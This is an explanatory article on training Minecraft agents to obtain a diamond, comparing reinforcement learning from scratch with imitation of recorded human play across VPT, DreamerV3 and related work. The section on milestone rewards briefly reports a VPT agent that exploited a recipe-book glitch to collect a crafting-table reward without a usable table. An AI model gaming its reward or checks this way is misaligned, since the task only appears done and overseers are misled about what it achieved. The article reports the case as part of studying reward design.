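# Minecraft agents: learning from human play versus reinforcement learning from scratch

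## What is the diamond task and what can it test?

The diamond task is a benchmark in artificial intelligence research in which a computer agent must obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft, starting with no items at a random spot in a new world. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes. Since 2019, several research teams have trained agents on this task starting from no prior knowledge, recordings of people playing, a learned model of how the game behaves, or a language model. Their results are evidence about how much an agent must learn from people to pursue a distant goal, and how much it can learn on its own.

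Minecraft came out in full in 2011 and has sold more than 425 million copies. Its world is made of blocks a metre across, with trees built from wood blocks and hills from dirt and stone. The player sees through the eyes of a character who can walk, swim, break almost any block and place it elsewhere. Players collect materials in an inventory and use fixed recipes to turn them into tools, furniture or weapons. In survival mode, which the diamond task uses, the character can starve, drown, burn or fall, and monsters appear at night and in dark caves. The game generates each world from a random number, so one player may start in a forest and another in a desert. It has no set reward or storyline, as Fan, Wang and colleagues noted in *MineDojo*, which introduced a suite of thousands of Minecraft tasks. Players choose their own goals, and researchers chose finding a diamond as a goal for their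 agents.

### From log to diamond

Diamonds lie deep underground, and only a good enough pickaxe can harvest them, so an agent has to collect or make other items first. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the agent DreamerV3, lists 12 items on the way.

| Item | How the player gets it, and why it has to wait for earlier items |
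|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree trunk until a block breaks. Bare hands are enough. |
| Plank | Craft it from a log. |
| Stick | Craft it from planks. |
| Crafting table | Craft it from planks. It opens a larger crafting grid, which every pickaxe needs. |
| Wooden pickaxe | Combine planks and sticks at the crafting table. |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with the wooden pickaxe. Bare hands break the stone but yield nothing. |
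| Stone pickaxe | Combine cobblestone and sticks at the crafting table. |
| Iron ore | Mine it with the stone pickaxe. A wooden one yields no ore. |
| Furnace | Craft it from cobblestone at the crafting table. |
| Iron ingot | Smelt iron ore in the furnace, with wood or coal as fuel. |
| Iron pickaxe | Combine iron ingots and sticks at the crafting table. |
| Diamond | Mine diamond ore with the iron pickaxe, the lowest tier that works. |

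One of each item is not enough. According to the Minecraft wiki on Fandom, a pickaxe takes two sticks and three units of its material, so the three pickaxes require six sticks, three planks, three cobblestones and three ingots. A player with only one piece of iron ore has to find two more. The order is also somewhat flexible. A furnace needs no iron, so a player can make one before mining the ore. In the game's Java edition, about 41% of the chests in village toolsmiths' houses contain an iron pickaxe, and a player who finds one can skip the whole chain and start digging for diamonds.

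In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed paid human players on the early steps. The players used the game's native interface, with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second, and crafted by dragging items in menus. Proficient players took a median of 50 seconds, or about 970 actions, to make a crafting table. Wooden tools took 1.2 minutes and stone tools took 2.3 minutes.

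Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, put the average time a human takes to get a diamond at 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 actions a second. The DreamerV3 paper also gives 20 minutes and cites Baker and colleagues, but they measured the time to a diamond *pickaxe*, which takes three diamonds and further crafting. Their players made one in fewer than half of the 20-minute sessions, so the median time to a pickaxe is more than 20 minutes, but how much more is unknown. For a single diamond, "about 20 minutes" is a fair but rough estimate, good to an order of magnitude.

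### How an agent learns to play

A *policy* is the function, here a neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. It gives π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), the probability of each action a at moment t, given the observations o up to then. If the screen shows a tree trunk at arm's length, a useful policy gives most of the probability to holding down the attack button.

A *reward* is a number that the training program issues when something the researchers want happens. In the 2021 MineRL Diamond competition, for example, a log earned 1 point, an iron pickaxe 256 and the diamond 1,024 (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*). Each item counted once per episode, or play-through. This is a *milestone reward* because it covers every item on the way to the diamond. A stricter scheme would reward only the diamond.

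*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Suppose an agent presses keys at random, happens to break a trunk and gets its point. The algorithm then raises the probability of the actions that came before. What it tries to increase is usually a discounted sum of rewards,

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

in which γ is a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. DreamerV3 used γ = 0.997. At that setting a reward 333 actions away, about 17 seconds of play, keeps 37% of its value, while a reward 24,000 actions away shrinks by a factor of about 5 × 10⁻³². Seen from the first tree, a lone diamond reward would be invisible. Milestones bring some reward within reach, though they also hand the agent a human-written list of the right intermediate steps.

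*Behavioural cloning* needs no reward. It trains a policy to predict the action a human took next, by minimising −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) over a set of recordings. If recorded players who face a tree trunk nearly always attack it, the clone will too, whether or not it needs wood.

*Pretraining* is training on a large and general body of data before training for a specific task. Baker and colleagues trained their agent to imitate the play in about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video before giving it any reward for tools. A *prior* is whatever inclines an agent towards some behaviours before it receives any reward, such as a habit of walking up to trees copied from those videos. An agent that learns *from scratch*, or tabula rasa, starts from random network weights, with no human demonstrations and no pretrained model, so it starts without any learned habit of approaching trees.

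### Why researchers adopted the task

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the DreamerV3 paper, gives the standard reasons why the diamond task is difficult: rewards are sparse, exploration is hard, the task is long and the worlds vary.

Rewards are extremely sparse when an agent plays through the native interface. Collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the character is already standing in front of a tree. Baker and colleagues estimate that a naive random policy would do this with probability (1/2)^60, which is less than one in a billion billion. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, so such an agent may never get a first success to learn from.

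Each attempt takes place in a new world, so an agent cannot pass the test by memorising a route to one particular diamond. It has to learn how to look for wood, iron and diamonds in unfamiliar terrain. It also has to keep what it gathers. Players can lose twenty minutes of progress in a second by dropping items by mistake, destroying them or dying, and lava and enemies are common at the depths where diamonds lie.

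Minecraft is also a practical choice for studying imitation, because it is so popular that the web holds an enormous amount of recorded play. Microsoft released Malmo, a free version of the game for experiments, in 2016. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) observed in *MineRL* that much of the work that followed used toy tasks, often with flat two-dimensional movement or small closed maps. They designed their own dataset to cover the full game. Volunteers joined a public server and installed a plug-in that recorded their play, producing more than 500 hours of demonstrations. These were cut into over 60 million pairs, each matching what the player saw and held with what the player did in that twentieth of a second. Obtaining a diamond was one of the dataset's six tasks, and it became the subject of yearly competitions from 2019 to 2021.

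### A natural experiment with loose controls

The diamond results resemble what social scientists call a natural experiment, in which a condition they would like to vary has varied without their intervention, as when one region changes a law and its neighbour does not. Many teams attempted the same task, and the starting knowledge differed from team to team. But nobody assigned the conditions or held the rest constant. Each team picked the approach it believed in, then chose controls, time limits and rewards to go with it. Three of the best-known agents show how much the set-ups differed: VPT, from Baker and colleagues' work on video pretraining; DreamerV3; and its successor Dreamer 4, from the 2025 paper by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap.

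| | VPT (2022) | DreamerV3 (2023) | Dreamer 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play in training | About 70,000 hours of online video | None | 2,541 hours of recordings by paid players |
| Controls | Native interface | Simplified: ready-made crafting actions, easier block breaking | Native interface |
| Practice in the real game | About 14 billion frames | 100 million actions | None |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
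| Target | Diamond pickaxe | Diamond | Diamond |

Voyager, a 2023 agent directed by a language model, plays through a scripting layer with high-level commands, so it never has to hold a button down for three seconds.

Suppose one agent finds diamonds without human data, while another, using the native interface, makes no progress without such data. The difference may come from the learning method, the controls, or both. A comparison across teams can show that something is possible. For example, one success from scratch refutes the claim that no agent can find diamonds without demonstrations, at least under that agent's conditions. But such a comparison cannot measure how much any one component contributed. Ablations provide better evidence of this, because a single team removes one component of its own agent, leaves the others unchanged, and measures how much performance drops.

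### Signs of a goal

To get a diamond, an agent must act competently and keep its actions aimed at the diamond as the situation changes. *Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that keeps moving towards an outcome and adjusts when circumstances change or a step fails. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, having a goal requires, but an observer can check for three signs of this behaviour without settling that question.

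One thing the diamond task can test is persistence. A persistent agent that meets a zombie on its way to dig for iron fights it and then resumes the search. Repetition can look similar, as when an agent keeps hitting trees for ten minutes, so it matters whether the agent stops once it has enough wood.

Recovery after a setback is harder to fake. Setbacks are routine in Minecraft because tools wear out. A stone pickaxe, for example, lasts 132 uses, according to Fandom. DreamerV3 and the 2021 competition both reward each item only once per episode, so a replacement pickaxe brings no reward in itself. An agent that lost its pickaxe and made another would be doing so either because of what the tool lets it do next or out of habit from training. Neither set-up tests recovery from the worst setback, death, because both end the episode there. In ordinary survival play, a human player who dies returns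 to life and can run back for the scattered items.

The remaining sign is switching to another method when the usual one is blocked. In the MineRL recordings, Guss and colleagues found that human players took longer paths to an item when the usual earlier items were unavailable. The evidence from agents is more ambiguous. After reinforcement learning, VPT burned old wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel once it moved on to iron tools. This could be a sensible substitution or a trick copied from experienced players, who do the same thing.

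An agent can show these signs of having a goal without being skilled. When Baker and colleagues asked human players to make a diamond pickaxe, the players obtained an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, a diamond in 15% and the diamond pickaxe in 12%. All of them had been told the goal and most fell short, so a low success rate is poor evidence that an agent has no goal. An agent can also be skilled without having a goal. A clone of expert players might cut down trees flawlessly and never use the wood. Success rates depend on both, so to separate them an experimenter can intervene, for instance by taking away the iron pickaxe just before the agent reaches the diamond. A clumsy agent with a goal would go back for more iron and perhaps die on the way, while a skilled one without a goal might carry on and hit the diamond ore with its bare hands.

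## How far does reinforcement learning get from scratch?

*The Blindfolded Controller* (2026), a paper on giving agents a head start, notes that an agent learning from scratch may act for a long time before it receives any reward. That time is easy to estimate for the first item in Minecraft, a log.

### Sixty attacks in a row

On the native interface, an agent must attack a log for 60 consecutive steps to break it, because releasing the button undoes the damage. Suppose an agent facing a tree attacks with probability p at each step, independently of its previous steps. The chance that its next 60 steps are all attacks is p⁶⁰. On average, it needs (1 − p⁶⁰) / (p⁶⁰(1 − p)) steps to complete its first run of 60 attacks.

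| Chance of attacking at each step | Chance that the next 60 steps are all attacks | Average wait for the first log, at 20 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 in 10¹⁹ | 3.7 billion years |
| 0.6 | 5 in 10¹⁴ | 81,000 years |
| 0.7 | 5 in 10¹⁰ | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.5 in a million | 2 days |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 5 minutes |
| 0.99 | 55% | 4 seconds |

An untrained network starts near 0.5, because it presses and releases the button about equally often. If it drifted to 0.6, the expected wait for its first log would be about 45,000 times shorter, but it would still have no log, so the algorithm would have no evidence that 0.6 is better than 0.5. At 0.9, the network gets a log every few minutes and ordinary reinforcement learning can take over, but it must first get from 0.5 to 0.9 without any reward.

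The real odds are worse, since the agent also has to keep its aim on the trunk. VPT's policy chooses at every step whether to move the mouse, and a random policy moves it half the time. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out so that it keeps trying things. This does not help either, because entropy for a single button is highest when the probability of pressing it is 0.5. Baker and colleagues argue that this kind of blind exploration works when there are few situations and actions to try, or when rewards are frequent, but is infeasible for the diamond pickaxe.

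One experiment trained a randomly initialised network alongside pretrained agents, with the same milestone rewards and an entropy bonus. After about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or 25 years of play, the network had earned almost no reward and had not learned to collect logs reliably. It did occasionally pick up sticks by breaking leaves, which break much faster than trunks. Sticks were on the list of rewarded items, but the network needed logs to make planks, and planks to make a crafting table.

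This was a single run at the learning rate that suited the pretrained agents, whereas another variant that struggled was tried at five learning rates. Better settings might have produced some logs. But the learning rate only controls how much an agent changes after a success, and this agent had no successes to learn from. Even an agent that attacked 70% of the time and never looked away from a tree would collect only two or three logs in 25 years.

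### Standard algorithms with easier controls

Reinforcement learning from scratch gets much further with the quicker block breaking and one-step crafting that Hafner and colleagues used for DreamerV3. They knew of no earlier success at learning the task this way, so they trained three established algorithms for comparison. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. Rainbow estimates the reward each possible action will lead to and favours the action with the highest estimate. IMPALA learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. Each agent got 1 point for each of the 12 milestones, with tiny adjustments for health lost or regained.

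After 100 million steps, IMPALA averaged 7.1 points, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1. An agent that collects the items in the usual order has a wooden pickaxe at five points and a stone one at seven. Some runs got as far as the iron pickaxe, the last item before the diamond. None found a diamond, although DreamerV3 did under the same conditions.

Ordinary PPO made wooden pickaxes with less than 1% of the practice used in Baker and colleagues' run, where a descendant of PPO could not reliably get wood. Besides the easier interface, Hafner and colleagues' agents received their inventory as a list of numbers and had episodes up to three times as long. Still, the 60-step attack, which the easier interface removed, is enough to explain why Baker and colleagues' agent failed at the first item.

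Hafner and colleagues gave these baselines a fair chance. They tuned the learning rate and entropy bonus of IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, and chose PPO's settings to work well across many tasks. But 100 million steps is a modest amount of training, and the results don't rule out that the baselines could obtain a diamond with more.

### Demonstrations against practice in the MineRL competitions

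The MineRL competitions of 2019 to 2021 let entrants combine recordings of human play with reinforcement learning. In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) explained that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning needed ever more practice, which fewer and fewer researchers had the resources to provide. The organisers therefore limited how much agents could practise and supplied the recordings to make up for it. They also changed the game's textures and shading between versions, so an agent could not rely on how one version looked.

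*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the top entries in the first year all used deep reinforcement learning, imitation or both. Nobody obtained a diamond that year or the next. In 2020 the organisers scrambled observations and actions into numbers with no readable meaning, so that entrants could not write instructions such as "if you have planks, craft sticks".

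In 2021 the competition split into two tracks. The research track kept the strict rules, which limited an agent to eight million steps of practice, or about 450 full episodes, and four days on one graphics processor. Entrants could not add their own rewards, and finalists submitted only their training code, which the organisers ran. The intro track allowed almost anything short of modifying the game, including hand-written behaviour and unlimited training. Kanervisto and colleagues reported the results on a scale where an agent that collects every item scores 1,571.

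| Track and place | Team | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, 1st | X3 | Reinforcement learning combined with imitation | 76.97 |
| Research, 2nd | WinOrGoHome | Imitation only | 22.97 |
| Research, 3rd | SneakySquids | Imitation only, starting from the language model GPT-2 | 14.35 |
| Research, 4th | JBR_HSE | Reinforcement learning that chooses among imitated skills | 10.33 |
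| Intro, 1st | WinOrGoHome | PPO with hand-designed actions and rewards | 645.55 |
| Intro, 2nd | X3 | Hand-written rules, with tree-chopping learned partly by imitation | 442.38 |

With only eight million steps to practise, all four leading teams relied on demonstrations. The winner combined them with reinforcement learning and nearly doubled 2020's best valid score of 39.55. JBR_HSE also combined the two but finished behind two teams that only imitated. Kanervisto and colleagues identify the wooden pickaxe as the point where the research entries' performance dropped. To make one, an agent has to put down its crafting table, face it and choose the right crafting action, but it needs to do this only once per episode, so a learner gets few examples.

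WinOrGoHome is the most informative team because it competed under both sets of rules. It used imitation in the research track. In the intro track, it used PPO, apparently without demonstrations, and obtained 21 diamonds in 100 episodes, using 2.5 billion frames of play, about 300 times the research allowance. But the team put a good deal of its own knowledge of Minecraft into the controls and rewards by reducing the controls to 20 useful actions, blocking some of them when they made no sense, and designing a more elaborate reward system.

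### A curriculum that finds its own order

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, used less specific guidance and no demonstrations. They set their agent 107 tasks, each to obtain a different item, from dirt to diamond tools. The agent was told which item to get and had five minutes to get it for a reward of 1. They counted an item as learned once the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time.

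When the program chose target items at random, the agent learned to obtain 17 of them, such as dirt, saplings and wooden tools. It spent most of its time attempting items far beyond its ability and learned nothing from those attempts. Kanitscheider and colleagues then added three things.

- A bonus for collecting any item on the list, whether or not it was the one requested, raised the total to 43. The bonus halved with each further copy of the same item.
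- Withdrawing the bonus for items the agent could already get more than 10% of the time raised it to about 70. Before this change, an agent asked for something hard could do better by gathering easy things.
- Choosing tasks by *learning progress* raised it to 82, including a few diamond items.

Learning progress means a recent change in the success rate. For each item the program keeps a fast-moving average of the success rate, p_fast, and a slower one, p_slow, and computes

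LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|.

If the agent's success with iron ingots starts to climb from 2%, the fast average rises first, and the resulting gap makes the program assign ingots more often. An item stuck at 0% or steady at 95% produces no gap, so the program rarely assigns it. The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as one from 60% to 70%.

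The absolute value matters because it also detects skills that are getting worse. In a version that tracked only improvement, the agent would get better at collecting saplings, spend more time on the surface, and forget how to mine. It reached 79 items but kept losing and relearning many of them.

Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent started from random weights and obtained diamond items two years before DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues account for this by limiting their claim to be first to agents trained without human data or a curriculum. The earlier agent's task also differed slightly from the diamond task. After an episode ended, the agent had a 50% chance of starting the next with its old inventory, so it could begin in a new world already holding an iron pickaxe. Kanitscheider and colleagues deliberately published the study as unfinished work, with one run for each version, though they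 found little variation between runs.

The controls were easier too. Each movement or attack lasted four game steps, which cut the 60 attacks needed for a log to 15 decisions. If the agent has even odds of attacking at each decision, this change alone raises its chance of getting the log to 1 in 32,768. Another action held the attack button down for as long as the current tool usually needs, so breaking a log took one decision. Crafting also took single actions, and the program hid any that were impossible at the time.

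### What "impossible from scratch" means

Baker and colleagues write that collecting logs with reinforcement learning from scratch is "near impossible" on the native interface, and their evidence supports this. It does not support the broader claim in their abstract that tasks like theirs are impossible to learn this way. When the attack button is simplified, several algorithms have completed most of the steps towards a diamond, and a few agents have obtained one.

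All of those agents were also rewarded for obtaining intermediate items, and these rewards carry human knowledge. Hafner and colleagues' version of the game has over 400 items, and a milestone list identifies the 11 that lead to a diamond. Without the list, an agent would have to find a diamond by chance to learn which items lead to it. The list does not show how to make the items, and because DreamerV3's scheme rewards each one equally, it does not give their order, which the game's recipes enforce. Kanitscheider and colleagues' list gives less guidance, because most of its 107 items are useless for getting a diamond.

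Milestones can also change which behaviour is best. Adding hand-designed rewards is called *reward shaping*, and *The Blindfolded Controller* cites a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that one form of it leaves the best policy unchanged. That form rewards each step with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a situation is, s is the situation before the step and s′ the one after. An agent that moves to a worse situation loses points. Milestone rewards lack this guarantee, because the agent keeps its points even if it then dies or loses the item that earned them.

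Whoever sets the reward for each milestone decides how much risk an agent should take to get a diamond. For example, a cautious agent might always make an iron pickaxe but never find a diamond, while a bolder one finds a diamond in half its episodes and dies after making the wooden pickaxe in the rest. If every milestone is worth one point, the cautious agent averages 11 points and the bolder one 8.5, so training favours the cautious agent. With the competition's weights, the averages are 547 and 795, and training favours the bolder agent instead.

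Reaching one milestone also doesn't always bring an agent closer to the next. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe. Digging straight down is the quickest way to reach cobblestone, but it leaves behind the crafting table the agent needs to make a stone pickaxe. A program that assigns rewards can also reward the wrong thing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a VPT agent that found a glitch in the recipe book that made a crafting table appear in its inventory without being crafted. The agent received the reward but had no working table.

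*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main Minecraft agents and lists none that reached a diamond from scratch on the native interface. The paper's own agent, Mirror, comes close to learning from scratch. The network that chooses its actions starts from random weights, practises on the native interface and receives no rewards or recorded human actions. After about 140 hours of play, it made a stone pickaxe in 73% of episodes, but it has not yet mined a diamond this way. It avoids the 60-attack problem because it learns at every step which action caused which change on the screen, so it does not have to fell a whole tree by luck first. However, it relies on a separate model, trained on nearly 3,000 hours of video of people playing, to guide it to the tree.

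## What does a model learn from watching people play?

Reinforcement learning from scratch does not get past the first tree on the native interface, but many online videos show people doing so. A video shows what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, and behavioural cloning needs both. VPT uses one network to infer the missing actions and trains a second to imitate them.

### From video to actions

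Baker and colleagues hired contractors at $20 an hour to play Minecraft, mostly however they liked, and recorded the game video along with every keypress and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers a player's action from the frames before and after it. The model's input is 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. On recordings held back from training, it got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

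Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of online video by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". Much of it was unsuitable because it showed other game modes or had a channel logo or the player's face over the picture. They paid workers to sort 8,800 sample images, trained a classifier on the results and kept only the footage it labeled suitable. That left about 70,000 hours, or eight years of continuous play.

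The inverse dynamics model then labelled every frame of this video with an action. It worked in overlapping windows and kept only the middle 64 predictions from each, so that nearly every guess drew on at least a second and a half of play on either side. Finally, a policy with half a billion parameters learned to predict those actions. It minimised the usual cloning loss, with inferred actions in place of recorded ones:

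−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ ~ p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T).

Here p is the inverse dynamics model and T is the last frame of the clip. The label aₜ depends on later frames, but the policy π receives only the frames up to t, because an agent playing the game cannot look ahead. Training took nine days on 720 graphics processors. The policy did not play the game during training, and it did not have to discover 60 attacks in a row by chance, because the videos contain many examples.

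### Why hindsight is easier

When the inventory menu appears on the screen, anyone who sees the frames before and after can tell that the player pressed E. Predicting the keypress from the earlier frames alone requires working out what the player wants and how they will go about it, as OpenAI explained when it announced VPT. In Baker and colleagues' comparison, the inverse dynamics model, which sees both earlier and later frames, needed about a hundredth as much data as a behavioural clone, which sees only the earlier ones.

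Morin, Byeon and colleagues (*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, 2026) traced this advantage to two causes. One is that inferring a past action is often simpler than predicting the next one. If a character in a maze moves from square (3, 5) to square (4, 5), the player pressed right, whatever the maze looks like and wherever the exit is. A linear classifier learned this rule perfectly, but no linear classifier could learn which way to go.

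The other cause is randomness in the expert's choices. On an open grid where the exit lies down and to the right, many routes are equally short, and an expert might choose between the two directions at random. A model can't predict that choice in advance, but it can infer it from the next frame. When Morin and colleagues made their expert more random, ordinary clones trained on little data got worse, while clones trained on inferred actions barely changed.

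Inferred labels helped greatly in nine of 16 simple arcade-style games and little or not at all in the other seven. The gains tended to be larger in games where the character moves only when the player makes it move, and isn't also carried by momentum or moving platforms.

### How good do the labels need to be?

Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pixels to Keys* that a single accuracy figure, such as VPT's 90.6%, can hide poor results on rare keys. One of their own models, for a racing game, reached 88.7% accuracy overall. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed presses and false alarms, it got 0.91 for the accelerator but 0.26 for the rarely used reset key. In Minecraft, players press the inventory key far less often than "forward", but crafting depends on it.

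Baker and colleagues tested how label quality affects the clone, though they did not publish figures for each key. They trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play, used each one to label the same set of early-game videos, and trained a clone on each set of labels. The clones crafted nothing when the labelling model was trained on less than 10 hours of play, and made no crafting tables when it was trained on less than 50. Beyond 100 hours, which would have cost about $2,000, the clones improved little or not at all. Labelling errors therefore probably did not limit the clones in the early game, though this test cannot rule out that they limited rarer skills such as smelting.

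Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes using VPT's method at a larger scale to build a system that operates ordinary computer software. The training data came from 40,000 hours of contractor recordings and 11 million hours of screen video. Training on inferred actions gave better mouse control than training on the contractors' recorded actions, but typing improved more slowly, which the company attributes to labelling errors.

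VPT's inverse dynamics model worked only for Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) introduced one trained on many games, and *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate the play in 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games.

### Play without a reward or an instruction

Baker and colleagues ran the finished policy, which they call the VPT foundation model, in 2,500 new worlds for an hour each. It received only the picture on the screen, with no reward or instruction.

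The model chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and sticks, and sometimes made a crafting table. It swam, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, made dye from flowers and fought the zombies that came out at night. It looted chests in villages. It also learned pillar jumping, in which the player climbs by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot.

But it crafted slowly, averaging 0.19 crafting tables an hour while the contractors made 5.44. It got no further toward a diamond and never made a wooden pickaxe.

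VPT's short memory may be part of the reason. It can look back over only 128 frames, or about six seconds (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability in Action*), and even a proficient player needs far longer than that to make a table. Earlier actions can guide the model only if some trace of them is still visible, such as logs in the row of items at the bottom of the screen. The training videos are another likely reason. Many show players who made their first table long ago, so the opening minutes of a new world are a small part of what the model learned to imitate.

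### The clone that stood still

Human players press nothing and leave the mouse still in 35% of frames, because they are waiting for something, thinking or fetching a glass of water. Early versions of the model, which were trained on all of these frames, were often idle more than 95% of the time.

Baker and colleagues do not explain this, but it resembles a known failure of behavioural cloning. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identified the *copycat problem*, in which a clone learns to repeat the previous action. This usually predicts the next action well, because people's actions change slowly compared with the frame rate. The clone therefore scores well on recorded data but plays badly, as *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes.

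A small error in predicting when to move again can leave a clone idle most of the time. Suppose human pauses last two seconds on average, so a motionless player has a 2.5% chance of moving again at each frame. A clone that begins pauses as often as people do but estimates that chance at 0.07%, an error of less than three percentage points, will spend 95% of its time idle. The person who went for water comes back for reasons that were never on the screen, and a motionless clone sees little change that would prompt it to move.

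To fix this, Baker and colleagues deleted idle frames from the training data, which raised all the crafting rates. Deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than deleting all of them, but they discovered this after training their largest models.

An early version of the policy also produced idle frames, even when the training data had none, because it decided on each key separately. Suppose players in some situation either move forward and attack, or move left and drop an item, equally often. A policy that treats the four keys as independent presses each with probability 1/2, so one time in 16 it presses none of them, which no player did. Baker and colleagues switched to a policy that chooses among 8,461 combinations of keys, including whether to move the mouse.

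Larger clones trained on more data may be less prone to copying their own past actions. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained policies on more than 8,300 hours of recorded play from many 3D games. They replaced some frames with ones from other scenes, left the record of past actions unchanged and measured how much the policies' predictions changed. If a policy only copied its past actions, its predictions would stay the same. The predictions generally changed more as the policies and their datasets grew, except with very little data. However, these policies receive their past actions as an input, which makes copying easier than it is for VPT, which has to infer them from the picture.

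### Two kinds of extra practice

*Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Baker and colleagues tried this with two datasets, still using only behavioural cloning. One was the opening minutes of online videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "episode 1". For the other, they asked contractors to start in a new world and build a basic house within 10 minutes.

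| | Early-game videos | House-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 3,000 hours | About 420 hours |
| Actions | Inferred | Recorded |
| Logs, compared with the foundation model | 4.3 times as many | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| New skills on the way to a diamond | None | Wooden tools, cobblestone, stone tools |

The early-game videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, so fine-tuning on them only made the model do more of what it could already do. After fine-tuning on the house-building recordings, the model also made wooden and stone pickaxes. Every recording began in a new world, and contractors often spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, so the data contained many examples of the steps the foundation model had missed.

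The actions in the house-building set were also recorded rather than inferred, and the contractors' version of the game looked the same as the one used to test the model. Baker and colleagues did not separate these factors, so the gain cannot be credited to the content alone.

If the 213-fold increase starts from the same 0.19 tables an hour, the fine-tuned model made about 40 crafting tables an hour, more than seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play. A player can make many tools at one table, so most of these would have been useless. The increase is clear evidence that the model learned how to craft, but weaker evidence that it crafted things when it needed them.

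### How much video does it take?

A network trained only on the house-building recordings did far worse than one that had first been trained on the online videos. To see how much video was needed, Baker and colleagues trained policies on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours. For up to 1,000 hours, they used contractors' recorded actions; for more, they used online video with inferred actions. Without fine-tuning, only policies trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. At $20 an hour, collecting that much play from contractors would have cost at least $100,000, and matching the full set would have cost over a million dollars.

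After fine-tuning on house-building, the policies pretrained on the most video made tables and wooden tools orders of magnitude more often than those pretrained on less. Only the policy pretrained on all 70,000 hours of video made stone tools. But that policy also had half a billion parameters, while the others in the comparison had 71 million, so its size may partly explain the result.

Yue and colleagues kept model size fixed and found a smooth trend across their games. Prediction error on unseen play followed the curve

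L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the amount of training data, L∞ is the error that no amount of data would remove and D_c is a fitted constant. For their largest model α was about 0.23, so each doubling of the data removed about 15% of the avoidable error. That is steady but slow progress, and lower prediction error does not guarantee better play.

### Why the smallest model looked best

Baker and colleagues also compared foundation models of 71 million, 248 million and 500 million parameters. The largest was best at predicting actions in online videos it had not seen. Before fine-tuning, the smallest played the game best and even made a few wooden tools. After fine-tuning on house-building, the order reversed and the largest played best.

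Their tentative explanation is that the larger models had fit too closely to the look of online video, which differs subtly from the picture the game produces. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model had the lowest prediction error on contractors' recordings, which come from the same game engine as the tests. After a few steps of fine-tuning, every model improved on a separate set of these recordings, and the largest did best. This fits the idea that the largest model already had the skills and only needed to adjust to the new picture. But the largest model had also trained for twice as many passes through the data as the others, so size may not be the only cause.

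Yue and colleagues later found that such small visual differences can matter a great deal. Their policies did well on recorded video but poorly in live games, partly because the recordings had been compressed. Another reason was that different programs shrank the recorded and live images, though their outputs look identical to a person. Using the same program for both reduced the problem, as did randomly altering colours, blur and position during training.

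The foundation model's hour-long sessions probably understate what it had learned. Its play stopped improving a third of the way through pretraining, but versions saved later continued to do better once Baker and colleagues fine-tuned them on house-building.

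## Does imitation pass on goals or only actions?

The VPT foundation model cut down trees and turned the logs into planks without a reward or an instruction. One explanation is that a model trained to imitate players takes on their goals. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2023) gives the example of a player who stands in front of a tree with an axe. Some players would chop the tree, and others would walk past it to explore. To predict the next few seconds, a network has to infer which of the two this player wants, so a network that predicts well should come to represent goals.

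The opposing explanation is that the network learns only which actions tend to follow which images. It attacks trees because players who see trees attack them. On this view, it has no goal to help it recover when the screen looks unlike anything in the training videos.

The evidence best supports a weak version of the view that imitation passes on goals. Agents trained by behavioural cloning can learn different behaviour for different goals, but cloning alone does little to make them stick to one goal.

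### A blend of many players' goals

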